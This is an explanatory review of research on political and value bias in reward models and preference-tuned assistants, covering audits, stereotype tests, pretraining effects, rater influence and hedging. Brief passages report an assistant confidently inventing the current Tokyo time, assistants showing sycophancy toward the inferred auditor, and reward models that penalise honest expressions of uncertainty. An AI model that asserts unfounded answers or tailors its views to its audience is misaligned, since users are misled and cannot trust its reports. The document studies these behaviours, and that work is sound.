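The models ranked income groups and political parties in similar orders, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.83. The correlation for levels of education was only 0.42, so the finding about education is less secure than the one about income.

Yang also added information to the prompt, such as a short biography, to indicate which group the reward models should represent. This had very little effect, and most models matched a group better without the added information.

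The order of the groups could be an artifact of Yang's method. If a reward model gave every option the same score, the method would turn those scores into equal percentages, and the model would appear closest to whichever group was most evenly divided. People with extreme ideologies probably give more lopsided answers than people who identify with neither main party, so equal scores would produce much the same ranking as Yang's models did. Adding a model with equal scores to the comparison would show how much of the ranking comes from this effect.

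### Why the two audits seem to disagree

Fulay and colleagues found that reward models lean left, yet the models Yang audited best match people from the South, a region that usually votes Republican. The two audits used mostly different reward models, but that can't fully explain the discrepancy, because both included the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM.

The results are compatible because the audits measured different things. TwinViews shows which of two statements scores higher. Yang's method shows whose spread of answers the scores resemble, and a model can favour the left answer while resembling a group that doesn't. Take an invented question with two options, where the left option scores 0.4 higher:

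| | Left answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's scores as percentages | 60% | 40% |
| An evenly divided group | 50% | 50% |
| A strongly left-leaning group | 85% | 15% |
| Language model after training at β = 5 | 88% | 12% |

The scores favour the left answer, as in TwinViews. They are also closer to the evenly divided group (10 points away) than to the left-leaning one (25 points away). Yang would report that the model aligns better with the divided group, and Fulay and colleagues would report a left lean.

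As the last row shows, a reward model that resembles a divided public can still produce an assistant that resembles one party. Yang's conversion is the same as the formula for the optimal policy when β is 1 and the base policy gives each option an equal chance. At β = 5, the trained model ends up 3 points from the left-leaning group and 38 from the divided one.

Deployed assistants look more partisan than Yang's reward models. According to *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six assistants were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 75–82% of the Pew questions that divided the parties most. This is consistent with amplification, but also with other explanations. There is also no reason to think those assistants learned from the reward models Yang tested.

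Paired statements are therefore more useful than survey matching for predicting which way an assistant will lean. Survey matching is better for finding groups whose views a reward model represents poorly, as long as the auditor accounts for how evenly opinion is divided within each group.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

An auditor who chooses which statements to test will only find the leanings she thought to look for. Christian and colleagues avoided this by using ten reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question. Their main question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

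Two reward models from the same developer ranked tokens noticeably differently. One ranked "love" and "wonder" near the top, along with "sonder", an invented word for realising that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The other ranked "freedom" first. Words for violence, slurs, and fragments of computer code were near the bottom. The model that ranked "freedom" first ranked "homosexuals" second-lowest, below "jihadists" and "raping".

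Christian and colleagues then compared the reward models with people, using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. They had the models score the same 7,000-plus items.

| Item | Rank among visitors | Average rank among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Sex | 70 | 2,023 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

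Christian and colleagues suspect that harmlessness training caused the low scores for identity groups. If the names of minority groups appear mostly in offensive answers that raters rejected, a reward model can learn to penalise the names themselves. The researchers didn't trace the scores to particular training examples, but another result supports their explanation. When they searched for the lowest-scoring short phrases, "Jews" appeared among them both for the question about the greatest thing ever and for the same question about the worst thing. A model that had learned to rate Jews negatively should have scored the word highly as an answer to the second question, so low scores on both look more like a penalty on the word itself.

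Avoiding a word can still distort an assistant's answers. Any accurate answer to the question of whom the Nazis murdered must mention Jews, and a reward model that subtracts points for the word raises the score of vaguer answers relative to accurate ones. The rest of the sentence may cancel the penalty, but researchers can't tell from one-word answers whether it does.

The website is an imperfect measure of human values because its visitors aren't representative, and choosing between two pictures is a different task from answering a question in one word. The models also didn't agree well with each other. Five ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and mathematics. The rank correlation between two reward models averaged 0.55, compared with 0.29 between a model and the visitors. These differences suggest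 that an auditor should give more weight to patterns that recur across models and questions than to any single score.

Two of those patterns are relevant to how an assistant words its conclusions. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, and in some models this held after the researchers accounted for how positive the words were. A conventional opinion may therefore have a small advantage over an unusual one, regardless of the evidence for either. Non-committal answers such as "depends" also scored well, both when the prompt asked for the best thing ever and when it asked for the worst. "Depends" is a reasonable answer to such questions, so this result is weak evidence of how a reward model would score an unnecessary hedge about nuclear safety.

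### Opposite biases that average to zero

An average can also hide a lean. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, evaluated 27 models, five of them in depth. One of their tests used StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that can continue with a stereotype or its opposite. The measure was the log-odds of the opposite scoring higher, so zero means no preference and negative numbers mean that the stereotype usually wins. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, scored −0.037 overall, which looks close to ideal. The breakdown by category is quite different (the last column converts the log-odds into percentages):

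| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Log-odds | Stereotype scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | −0.560 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | −0.315 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | +0.289 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | +0.416 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | −0.037 | 49% |

Skywork-8B favoured stereotypes about gender and jobs and disfavoured those about race and religion, though the religion result is less certain because there were few pairs. All five models favoured gender stereotypes. In the larger pool, 12 of the 16 dedicated reward models favoured them by a statistically significant margin, and none significantly disfavoured them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not gender and occupational ones. If they are right, one possible reason is that raters notice an offensive remark about race more readily than an assumption that a nurse is a woman,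 though the study had no data on raters.

The same thing could happen in a political audit. If a reward model leaned left on climate and just as far to the right on taxation, its average lean would be zero, but an assistant trained on it would still be skewed on both issues.

Two tests of the same bias can also give different results. ArmoRM-8B, another popular model, had almost no preference between sentences that differed only in a male or female pronoun, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Skywork-8B scored the male sentence higher in about 73% of the pronoun pairs, but in 61% when the prompt explicitly asked for a completion.

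Wording made an even bigger difference on moral questions. One test paired acceptable actions with unacceptable ones. When the actions were presented as replies to a generic question, INF-ORM-70B, a large model, scored the acceptable action higher in only 39% of properly matched pairs. The figure rose to 99.6% when the prompt included an explicit instruction. The model could distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so its low result was an artifact of the format.

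This is a serious problem for any audit that scores statements out of context. The moral test had correct answers, so the researchers could see that something was wrong with the format. TwinViews has no correct answers, so a lean caused by the format would look like a real one. Yang varied the layout on only one survey question and found that the order of the scores stayed the same. The TwinViews lean would be more convincing if it persisted across several prompts, including ones that ask for a fair answer or an accurate one.

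Reward models did better when a test included more context. In a set of short stories, the five models scored the action that followed a social norm above the one that broke it in 88–95% of cases, even though the prompt didn't mention the norm. Assistants' answers are more like these stories than like bare statements, which is some reason to hope that reward models judge those answers more sensibly than the one-word tests suggest.

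A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favour irrelevant text. Four of the five models scored a stereotypical but relevant continuation above an irrelevant sentence in 87–95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most strongly, scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of them. This pattern largely disappeared when the prompt asked for a continuation. Using such a model to choose the best of several answers could favour irrelevant ones, though Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't test this.

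### Newer reward models

Most of this evidence concerns old models. Yang ran the audit between March and November 2024, and the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely also date from 2024. Reward models have since improved a great deal on general benchmarks. On one of these, RM-Bench, an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters averages 67.6, while the best model in Skywork's V2 series averages 96.0 with only 8 billion, according to figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

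Most tests of the V2 series have not examined opinions. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured how reworded prompts and restyled answers affect reward models, and found that some kinds of restyling had statistically significant effects on two V2 models. Style could therefore confound any comparison of left and right statements. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) used profiles based on the World Values Survey to test whether reward models, including a newer Skywork model, can score answers according to a user's stated values. This is closer to Yang's steering experiment than to a test of which conclusions a model scores highly by default.

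Better benchmark results don't reliably indicate less bias. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on questions of safety and morality, but at −0.09 with the size of a model's gender bias on the pronoun test. Higher-ranked models did avoid racial and religious stereotypes more often, mostly because of differences between families of base models. A developer who switches to a higher-scoring reward model could therefore get better judgements of safety but the same political lean. She could check by scoring the TwinViews pairs with both models, ideally after rewriting the pairs to match in tone.

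## How much of the skew comes from the raters?

A reward model can favour a conclusion without having learned the preference from raters. Fulay and colleagues trained reward models only on facts, and the models still mostly leaned left. At least six things could make an assistant favour a conclusion, and each would produce a different result when a researcher changes one part of the training.

| Possible cause | What would single it out |
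|---|---|
| Pretraining text | The lean is present before any tuning and changes with the text |
| Supervised examples | The lean appears during supervised tuning and differs between sets of examples |
| Written policy | A new rule changes the lean, with the same raters |
| Raters | Different raters produce different models, with the same answers and the same rule |
| Judge models | A different judge changes the lean, with the same written criteria |
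| Better evidence for one side | The lean follows the evidence, whichever side it supports |

The last of these is not a cause of skew, since skew is by definition what the evidence doesn't account for, but an auditor still has to rule it out. For example, an assistant that always answers that nuclear power is safer than coal isn't skewed towards nuclear power, because the evidence supports that answer.

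### Why there is no single percentage

Taking logarithms of the earlier formula for the odds separates the base policy's contribution from that of the ratings:

log-odds after training = log-odds before + β × reward gap

Suppose pretraining and supervised tuning produce a model that gives the hedged nuclear answer 80% of the time and the flat one 20%. Raters then prefer the hedged answer by 60 to 40. At β = 5, training on those ratings raises the hedged answer's share to 97%. The ratings account for 2.0 of the final 3.4 units of log-odds, or about 59%. In percentage points, the hedged answer's share was already 30 points above an even split before rating, and the ratings added only 17. Both calculations are correct, so whether raters cause "most" of a skew depends on the scale used to measure it.

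The calculation also attributes the whole reward gap to the raters, although part of it may come from the language model that the reward model is built on.

### What reward models inherit

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues used ten leading public reward models to score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world. Six of the reward models were built on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. The researchers focused on two groups of words from a dictionary that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friendship", concern relationships.

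For answers about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores depended on what the words mean and not just on how common they are. Even so, the ten highest-scoring words in a Llama-based model included more communion words than agency words (3.7 and 2.3 on average), compared with five and none in a Gemma-based model.

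A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Words about authority ranked higher in Llama-based models whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. That looks more like a bias towards the words themselves than a difference in values.

The researchers found the agency-communion split in the underlying language models too, including versions that had been through pretraining alone. They also used the algebra behind DPO to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. The ratio of the two models' probabilities for a word, q/p, can be enormous for junk words that neither model would write, so the researchers weighted its logarithm by the average of the two probabilities:

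score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

The calculation covered 21 pairings of tuned Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, with Gemma as the starting point. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The public reward models had been trained on different datasets, which could have explained some of the split, so the researchers trained their own from a small Gemma and a small Llama model, using the same settings and comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Agency words rose in the Gemma-based model and communion words rose in the Llama-based one, which brought the two models closer together. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data generally meant a smaller gap, and the researchers estimate that mitigating it takes roughly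 100,000 comparisons or more.

A reward model built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two remained even after 100,000 comparisons. A large gap also remained between some public Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their developers had used a training method designed to preserve the underlying language model's abilities.

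In the team's earlier one-word study, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variation in how differently ten reward models ranked words. This is the closest thing to an overall figure, but the other 73% includes model size and training method as well as ratings. The controlled runs started from versions of Gemma and Llama that had already been tuned, so earlier feedback may have contributed to the starting gap. It probably wasn't the main source, because the purely pretrained versions had the same split. These results don't show how a reward model that favours the word "freedom" would score a paragraph about nuclear power.

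### Political text in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from six datasets used to train three open models and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most were neutral. The four pretraining datasets had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Of the three models, only OLMo 3 has public tuning data, and there the ratio was 6.3 in the supervised examples and 4.5 in the preference comparisons.

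Labelling errors probably don't explain the imbalance. In a test on news articles, the labelling models missed 41% of left-leaning articles but only 25% of right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher.

Ceron and colleagues then measured the models' stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, and found a correlation of 0.88 with the stances in the training data. Most of the models already showed this pattern before tuning, as we would expect if pretraining text caused the lean. But the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because stances on the eight issues were very similar across the pretraining datasets. A model's stances would probably also correlate with those in a dataset it wasn't trained on.

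The ratio of 4.5 in the comparisons isn't evidence that raters preferred left-leaning answers, because the two answers in a pair may both lean left. If most pairs are like that, the comparisons don't push a model left or right, however many left-leaning documents the dataset contains.

### Opinions before and after tuning

Researchers can better estimate how much raters contribute to the skew by testing a model before and after tuning. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 survey questions. The table gives some of the results, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match with a group's answers.

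| Group | OpenAI, base | OpenAI, tuned | AI21, base | AI21, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

OpenAI's tuned model, text-davinci-003, matched all four groups less well than its base model did, but the drop was smaller for liberals and high earners. The match worsened overall because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. AI21's tuned model changed much less, but in the same direction.

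Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups OpenAI's tuned models matched best resembled the young, educated raters described in the InstructGPT paper. This resemblance doesn't establish that the raters caused the skew, because the survey of 19 raters behind that description didn't ask about politics. Santurkar and colleagues also caution that OpenAI's production data and raters are not public. Since tuning can include supervised examples as well as ratings, comparing a model's first and last versions can't separate their effects.

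In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated them by testing Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at many points during training. At each point, a model answered 550 questions about contested topics, and GPT-4o classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised tuning changed the models quickly. On immigration, one Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral when trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, the same model became only 1 point more neutral but 15 points more supportive.

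Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation with two standard datasets and concluded that it rarely realigns a model's values. The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, so the model learns little from them about which stance to take.

The paper's conclusion is a little too strong for its results. With UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points under one training algorithm and 27 under another, while DPO raised support by 1 point and opposition by 10. The choice of algorithm must explain that difference, since the ratings were identical. Human raters also didn't directly cause these shifts, because an AI model produced UltraFeedback's ratings. With the other dataset, Anthropic's early human comparisons, the models' stances on abortion, the topic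 plotted in the paper, stayed fairly stable.

Raters may also have influenced the supervised stage. OpenAI had tuned GPT-3.5 on human feedback before its answers ended up in WildChat, where 72% of the sampled examples were neutral. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5's tendency to give refusal-style answers. If so, the tastes of OpenAI's raters, or the rules they followed, influenced a Llama model through its supervised examples. An analysis that assigns each change to a training stage would miss this influence.

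To test how ratings would affect a model if they gave a clearer signal, Bhatia and colleagues built comparisons for 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. DPO strongly reinforced stances that were already common after supervised tuning, but moved the model only partway towards uncommon ones. PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a separate reward model, changed support for immigration by at most 2 points in the example they describe. It moved the model further when they relaxed the penalty for departing from the base policy.

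### Changing the mix of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the balance of opinion directly. They chose survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and wrote 25 paraphrases of each training question. They made eleven training sets in which the share of examples giving the first group's answer ranged from 0% to 100%. They trained three open models with five sequences of supervised tuning, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several sampled answers.

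In all five sequences, models that answered directly favoured one party's answers by more than their training sets did. The lean also spread, more weakly, to questions outside the training set. The amplification was milder when the models reasoned before answering.

This is good causal evidence that an imbalance in opinions can grow during training, but it isn't direct evidence about raters. The "preferred" answers came from survey majorities, and every opinion example took a side, unlike most real comparisons.

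Liu and colleagues also tried to remove an existing lean. A second round of supervised tuning on a roughly balanced training set removed it, but DPO with balanced data left it nearly unchanged. Balanced ratings may not undo the skew from earlier training, so a developer could hire perfectly balanced raters and still release a skewed assistant.

### Changing the raters

A more direct test is to have different people judge answers from the same pool. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. The researchers then used DPO to tune seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups.

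Models tuned on liberals' ratings improved in emotional awareness by 5.0 percentage points more than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. Improvement on the same quality differed by 4.7 points between models tuned on White and Black participants' ratings, and improvement on toxicity differed by 3.4 points between those tuned on women's and men's. So the choice of raters can change a model, at least on the quality they are rating. But agreement about toxicity within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Each answer also had only about three raters, so the groups can't have judged exactly the same answers.

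How the researchers used the ratings also mattered. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than training on the majority vote. This figure is relative, so it can't be compared directly with the differences between groups, but it means two developers could hire the same raters and get different models.

Ali and colleagues measured qualities that people had been asked to judge, not opinions on other subjects. *PRISM-X* also found that raters mainly influenced style. Tuning on human preferences made a model's first replies 71 characters longer on average and amplified traits that people rewarded. Once the researchers accounted for length, specificity was the best predictor of a high rating.

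### Neutral conversations from four countries

Raters' opinions might also reach a model indirectly, through their judgements of ordinary conversations. Researchers at Stanford tested this in a small experiment with the PRISM data. They left out conversations in which participants had been asked to discuss values or controversies, and took about 600 comparisons from each of four countries. For each country, they used DPO to train a copy of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. They then compared the copies' answers with national results on questions from a set of 2,556 international survey questions.

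The raters' opinions did not reliably appear in the copies. The table shows how much closer each copy was to opinion in its raters' country than to the average of the other three countries, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1.

| Raters' country | Own-country advantage |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +0.021 |
| United States | +0.022 |
| Mexico | −0.016 |
| Chile | −0.033 |

All four uncertainty ranges included zero. Every copy matched British and American opinion better (about 0.74) than Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72), which is a simple explanation for the pattern of signs. British and American raters would seem to have an advantage even if their ratings had no effect on the copies' opinions.

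The two copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks, but only 3 of 22 measured features differed reliably. A classifier correctly identified the copy from its style 53% of the time, but its results varied too much to distinguish that from guessing.

This null result is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. The model was tiny, and 600 choices between two answers carry at most 600 bits of information. PRISM participants also wrote their own prompts, so even a positive result could have come from what people in each country talked about instead of how they rated the replies. And the data are in English, so they may not capture how people in Chile or Mexico judge answers in Spanish.

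Country-specific preferences are hard to define in this dataset. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) counts a preference as specific to a country if it disagrees with a global reward model, and warns against reading such preferences as authentic cultural values. Deliberately tuning a model towards a country can also fail to bring it closer to that country's views. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), tuning aimed at Germany improved the match with Germans' survey answers in 18 of 48 comparisons (37.5%), compared with 38.0% for other countries. That experiment is only indirectly relevant, since cultural tuning needn't involve ratings.

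However, opinions can pass from one model to another through neutral material. Liu and colleagues gave models with opposite leanings 5,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained smaller models on the answers, and these picked up some of the original models' leanings, even from the mathematics answers.

The results differ possibly because a teacher model writes the whole answer, while a rater only chooses between existing answers. A judge model that only picks the better answer is more like a rater in this respect, and Liu and colleagues didn't test one. But a developer who replaces human-written examples with a model's answers could import that model's opinions, even if none of the examples mentions a contested subject.

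### What can be attributed to raters

The evidence for raters' influence is strongest for style and for the qualities they are asked to judge. Raters can probably change a model's opinions too, if they compare enough pairs of responses with opposing conclusions, but standard datasets seem to contain few such pairs. For a broad political lean, pretraining text and supervised examples are at least as plausible a main source as raters are.

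Unnecessary hedging is more plausibly due to raters. The flat and hedged nuclear answers can contain the same facts and lean the same way, so researchers who compare only stances might treat the difference as style. But hedging changes how firmly the model endorses the conclusion. Raters who consistently reward a cautious tone could weaken a model's conclusions without changing which side it takes.

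Outsiders can't separate the causes of the skew in deployed assistants. They would need the pretrained model, the supervised examples, the rules and the comparisons, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish in full for their leading models. The assistants' final behaviour is a poor substitute for this information. In one test, Liu and colleagues told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the opposing party's answer. Models that had leaned Democratic since the first stage of training switched on 14% of questions, while those that had started neutral and become Democratic later switched on 39%. How often a model switches may therefore help show when it acquired its lean, but an outsider would need similar models with known training histories to interpret the result.

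A developer could measure the raters' share much more directly by having two different groups judge the same answers under the same rules, training one copy of the model on each group's choices, and comparing the conclusions the two copies endorse.

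## Why do models hedge on some questions and not on others?

Models often give wrong answers to trivia questions without hedging, yet add warnings to most answers about household safety. One explanation is that preference optimisation trains models to give answers raters approve of, and raters favour caution only on some questions. They prefer a plain answer to an ordinary factual question, perhaps because it sounds competent, but criteria about harm, humility and balance give them a reason to prefer a caveat when the question is sensitive.

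DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that raters reward fluent, complete answers and penalize admissions of doubt, so training produces a model that asserts things whether or not it has grounds for them. In one example, a user asked a commercial model for the current time in Tokyo. The model answered 3:47 PM, and only admitted that it had no access to the time when the user questioned the answer. DeVilling compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without regard for whether it is true.

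DeVilling's essay presents no new data, and its account does not easily explain why InstructGPT hedged too much after OpenAI told raters to reward humility. DeVilling's account and the two-pressure account both predict confident answers to trivia. On sensitive subjects, DeVilling's predicts the same confident tone, while the two-pressure account predicts caveats.

### The penalty on uncertainty

There is good evidence for the first pressure. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used an OpenAssistant reward model to score answers about capital cities, worded in 30 ways that language models commonly use.

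| Wording | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | "It's Nouakchott." | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott." | 0.82 |
| Uncertain | "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." | −1.86 |

The reward model didn't favour displays of confidence, since emphatic answers scored well below plain ones. The comparisons it had learned from show a similar pattern. People chose texts with expressions of uncertainty 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. So the raters disliked uncertainty but had no liking for emphasis. (One of the four datasets was synthetic, so not every choice was a person's.)

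The reward model penalizes hedging far more than raters do. If "9% less often" means a split of about 54.5 to 45.5, the Bradley-Terry formula gives plain texts a lead of about 0.2. The reward model gave plain answers a lead of 5.9, which would predict that 99.7% of raters prefer them. The comparison is rough, because the datasets contain summaries and long conversations in which a hedge is one feature among many. Hedging a correct answer about the capital of Mauritania is also a real fault. Still, the gap is a reason not to infer how strongly raters feel from a reward model's scores.

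Zhou and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. When they prompted an early GPT-3 model and its supervised-tuned successor to express confidence, both produced more uncertain expressions than emphatic ones. The version tuned on human feedback produced more emphatic ones. This fits the scores in the table, in which emphatic wording scores higher than uncertain wording, and plain wording scores higher than both. Without such a prompt, no more than 5% of answers across the nine models they tested contained an expression of confidence.

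Newer reward models still penalise uncertainty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model and three from Skywork's V2 series. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to factual, reasoning and maths questions. In their view, a reward model that can do the task should rank the four possible answers like this:

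correct and plain ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and plain

All five models mistakenly preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones. Adding a single phrase of doubt to only the correct answer sometimes made them choose a wrong one instead, lowering their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

Some of the failures in the first result may be factual errors, since a reward model that mistakes a wrong answer for the right one should score it higher without the hedge. Factual errors are a weaker explanation for the second result. The reward models could pick out many of those correct answers when neither option was hedged, so the hedge itself must have changed the ranking. Fein and colleagues also propose a fix. Their questions all had known answers and none was chosen for being sensitive, so we can't tell from the study whether the penalty shrinks or reverses on sensitive subjects.

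### How often models hedge when they are wrong

The finished models behave much as one would expect from these scores. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five recent open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

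The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge, but the researchers defined hedges fairly strictly and counted "likely" and "generally" as plain statements. Their instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may also have discouraged hedging. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The wrong answers were usually plain statements, the wording that Zhou and colleagues' reward model scored highest.

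Models hedged more often when they were wrong, on 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. But wording alone would help a reader spot errors only slightly better than chance. If she were given one wrong answer and one correct answer, chose the hedged one as wrong, and guessed when both were equally confident, she would be right 56% of the time.

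The incomplete questions are more revealing because the prompt often didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. Models asked for clarification or declined on 33.7% of them. When they answered, their error rate rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. The reported rates imply that hedging rose only from about 14% of answers to complete questions to 22% of answers to incomplete ones. Models therefore gave an unhedged guess on about half of all the incomplete questions. They mentioned the missing detail or stated what they had assumed in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

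Raters may not be the only reason models guess instead of hedging. Sadi and colleagues point out that tests which score only accuracy also encourage guessing, since a model gets no credit for asking what the user meant. A developer who selects models by their scores on such tests would favour those that guess without hedging, even if raters had no preference about wording.

### Caveats on sensitive subjects

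The evidence for the second pressure is weaker. Sadi and colleagues also asked 50 harmless questions about safety, such as why one should never mix bleach and ammonia. The models included a safety caveat in 90.8% of their answers. Claiming expertise did not significantly reduce this rate, which was 94.4% when the user claimed to be a physician and 89.6% when the user claimed to be a pharmacology researcher. The rate was highest, at 99.2%, when the question came after "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this", although some of the questions, such as those about ladders or grease fires, did not involve a prescription.

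Comparing the 90.8% with the 14% for ordinary questions doesn't confirm the two-pressure account, because a safety caveat is not necessarily a hedge. An answer can warn the reader to open a window and still state without reservation that bleach and ammonia produce toxic gas. The study also didn't count caveats in answers to the ordinary questions, so there is no baseline for the 90.8%.

These results count against the idea that training produces one confident tone for every subject. So do a smaller finding from the same study, that raters judged 67.8% of answers to fully specified opinion questions to be balanced, and the developers' instructions to raters about humility and balance. None of this shows whether models weaken conclusions that the evidence supports.

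### Four kinds of question

Testing for that requires separating whether a question is open, because the evidence is incomplete, from whether it is touchy, because an answer might offend people or look partisan. The two often go together. Here is one example of each combination.

| | Socially safe | Socially touchy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence settled | Does water boil at a lower temperature on a mountain? | Is nuclear power safer than coal per unit of energy? |
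| Evidence open | Why do people yawn? | Do modest rises in the minimum wage cost jobs? |

A model might hedge because the evidence is unsettled or because the topic is socially sensitive. Either kind of model would hedge on the minimum wage, which is both open and touchy, and answer plainly about boiling water, which is neither. An auditor can distinguish them by asking about nuclear safety, which is settled but touchy, and why people yawn, which is open but safe. Hedging on nuclear safety is a sign of skew. So is a flat answer about yawning, if the model hedges on equally open questions that are touchy.

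The two pressures can be written as a simple formula for how much higher a hedged answer scores than a plain one:

advantage of hedging = a · open + b · touchy − c

Here "open" and "touchy" are each 1 if the description applies and 0 if it doesn't. Raters' general dislike of uncertainty is c, while a is how much more they like a hedge when the evidence is open, and b is how much more they like one when the subject is touchy. Raters who can't check the evidence will have a small a, but anyone can tell that a subject is touchy.

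Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.8 and c is 0.4, and the base policy hedges on 30% of answers to every kind of question. These numbers are invented. At β = 5, the trained model would hedge at the following rates:

| | Socially safe | Socially touchy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence settled | 5% | 76% |
| Evidence open | 14% | 90% |

On average, the model hedges about 11 percentage points more when the evidence is open, and about 73 points more when the subject is touchy. It would hedge on nuclear safety more than five times as often as on yawning, although it has better grounds for a firm answer about nuclear safety. Setting b to zero would remove this skew, but the model would still hedge on only 14% of open questions, so it would be overconfident about both touchy and safe subjects.

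The incomplete questions in Sadi and colleagues' study resemble those in the yawning cell, because they were socially safe and many had no determinate answer as worded. The models often guessed without hedging, which is decent evidence that they hedge too little on such questions. However, a missing detail in a prompt differs from an unsolved scientific problem, because a model can ask the user for the detail. The nuclear cell matters most for judging skew, and the safety questions are a poor substitute for it because they are sensitive for reasons other than politics, as a warning about bleach is.

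A proper test would compare sensitive and non-sensitive topics, using dozens of settled and dozens of unsettled questions for each group. Independent experts would decide beforehand which questions the evidence settles. The test would also have to check that the models were equally accurate on the settled questions in both groups. Otherwise, a model might hedge on nuclear power because it is less reliable on that subject, and the hedge would be a fair warning that the model could be wrong, even though the evidence is settled. The test should count only hedges on the conclusion itself, not on details such as the size of the gap between nuclear power and coal. Audits of political answers use paired prompts to look for uneven hedging, which avoids some of these problems but doesn't separate the effect of a topic's sensitivity from the effect of the evidence.

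### The same questions in different languages

Hedging also varies with the language of the question. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o the same 7,494 exam questions in five languages and prompted it to include an expression of confidence. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions were weak, such as "I think". In Mandarin, 80% were strong, compared with 53% in German and 42% in English.

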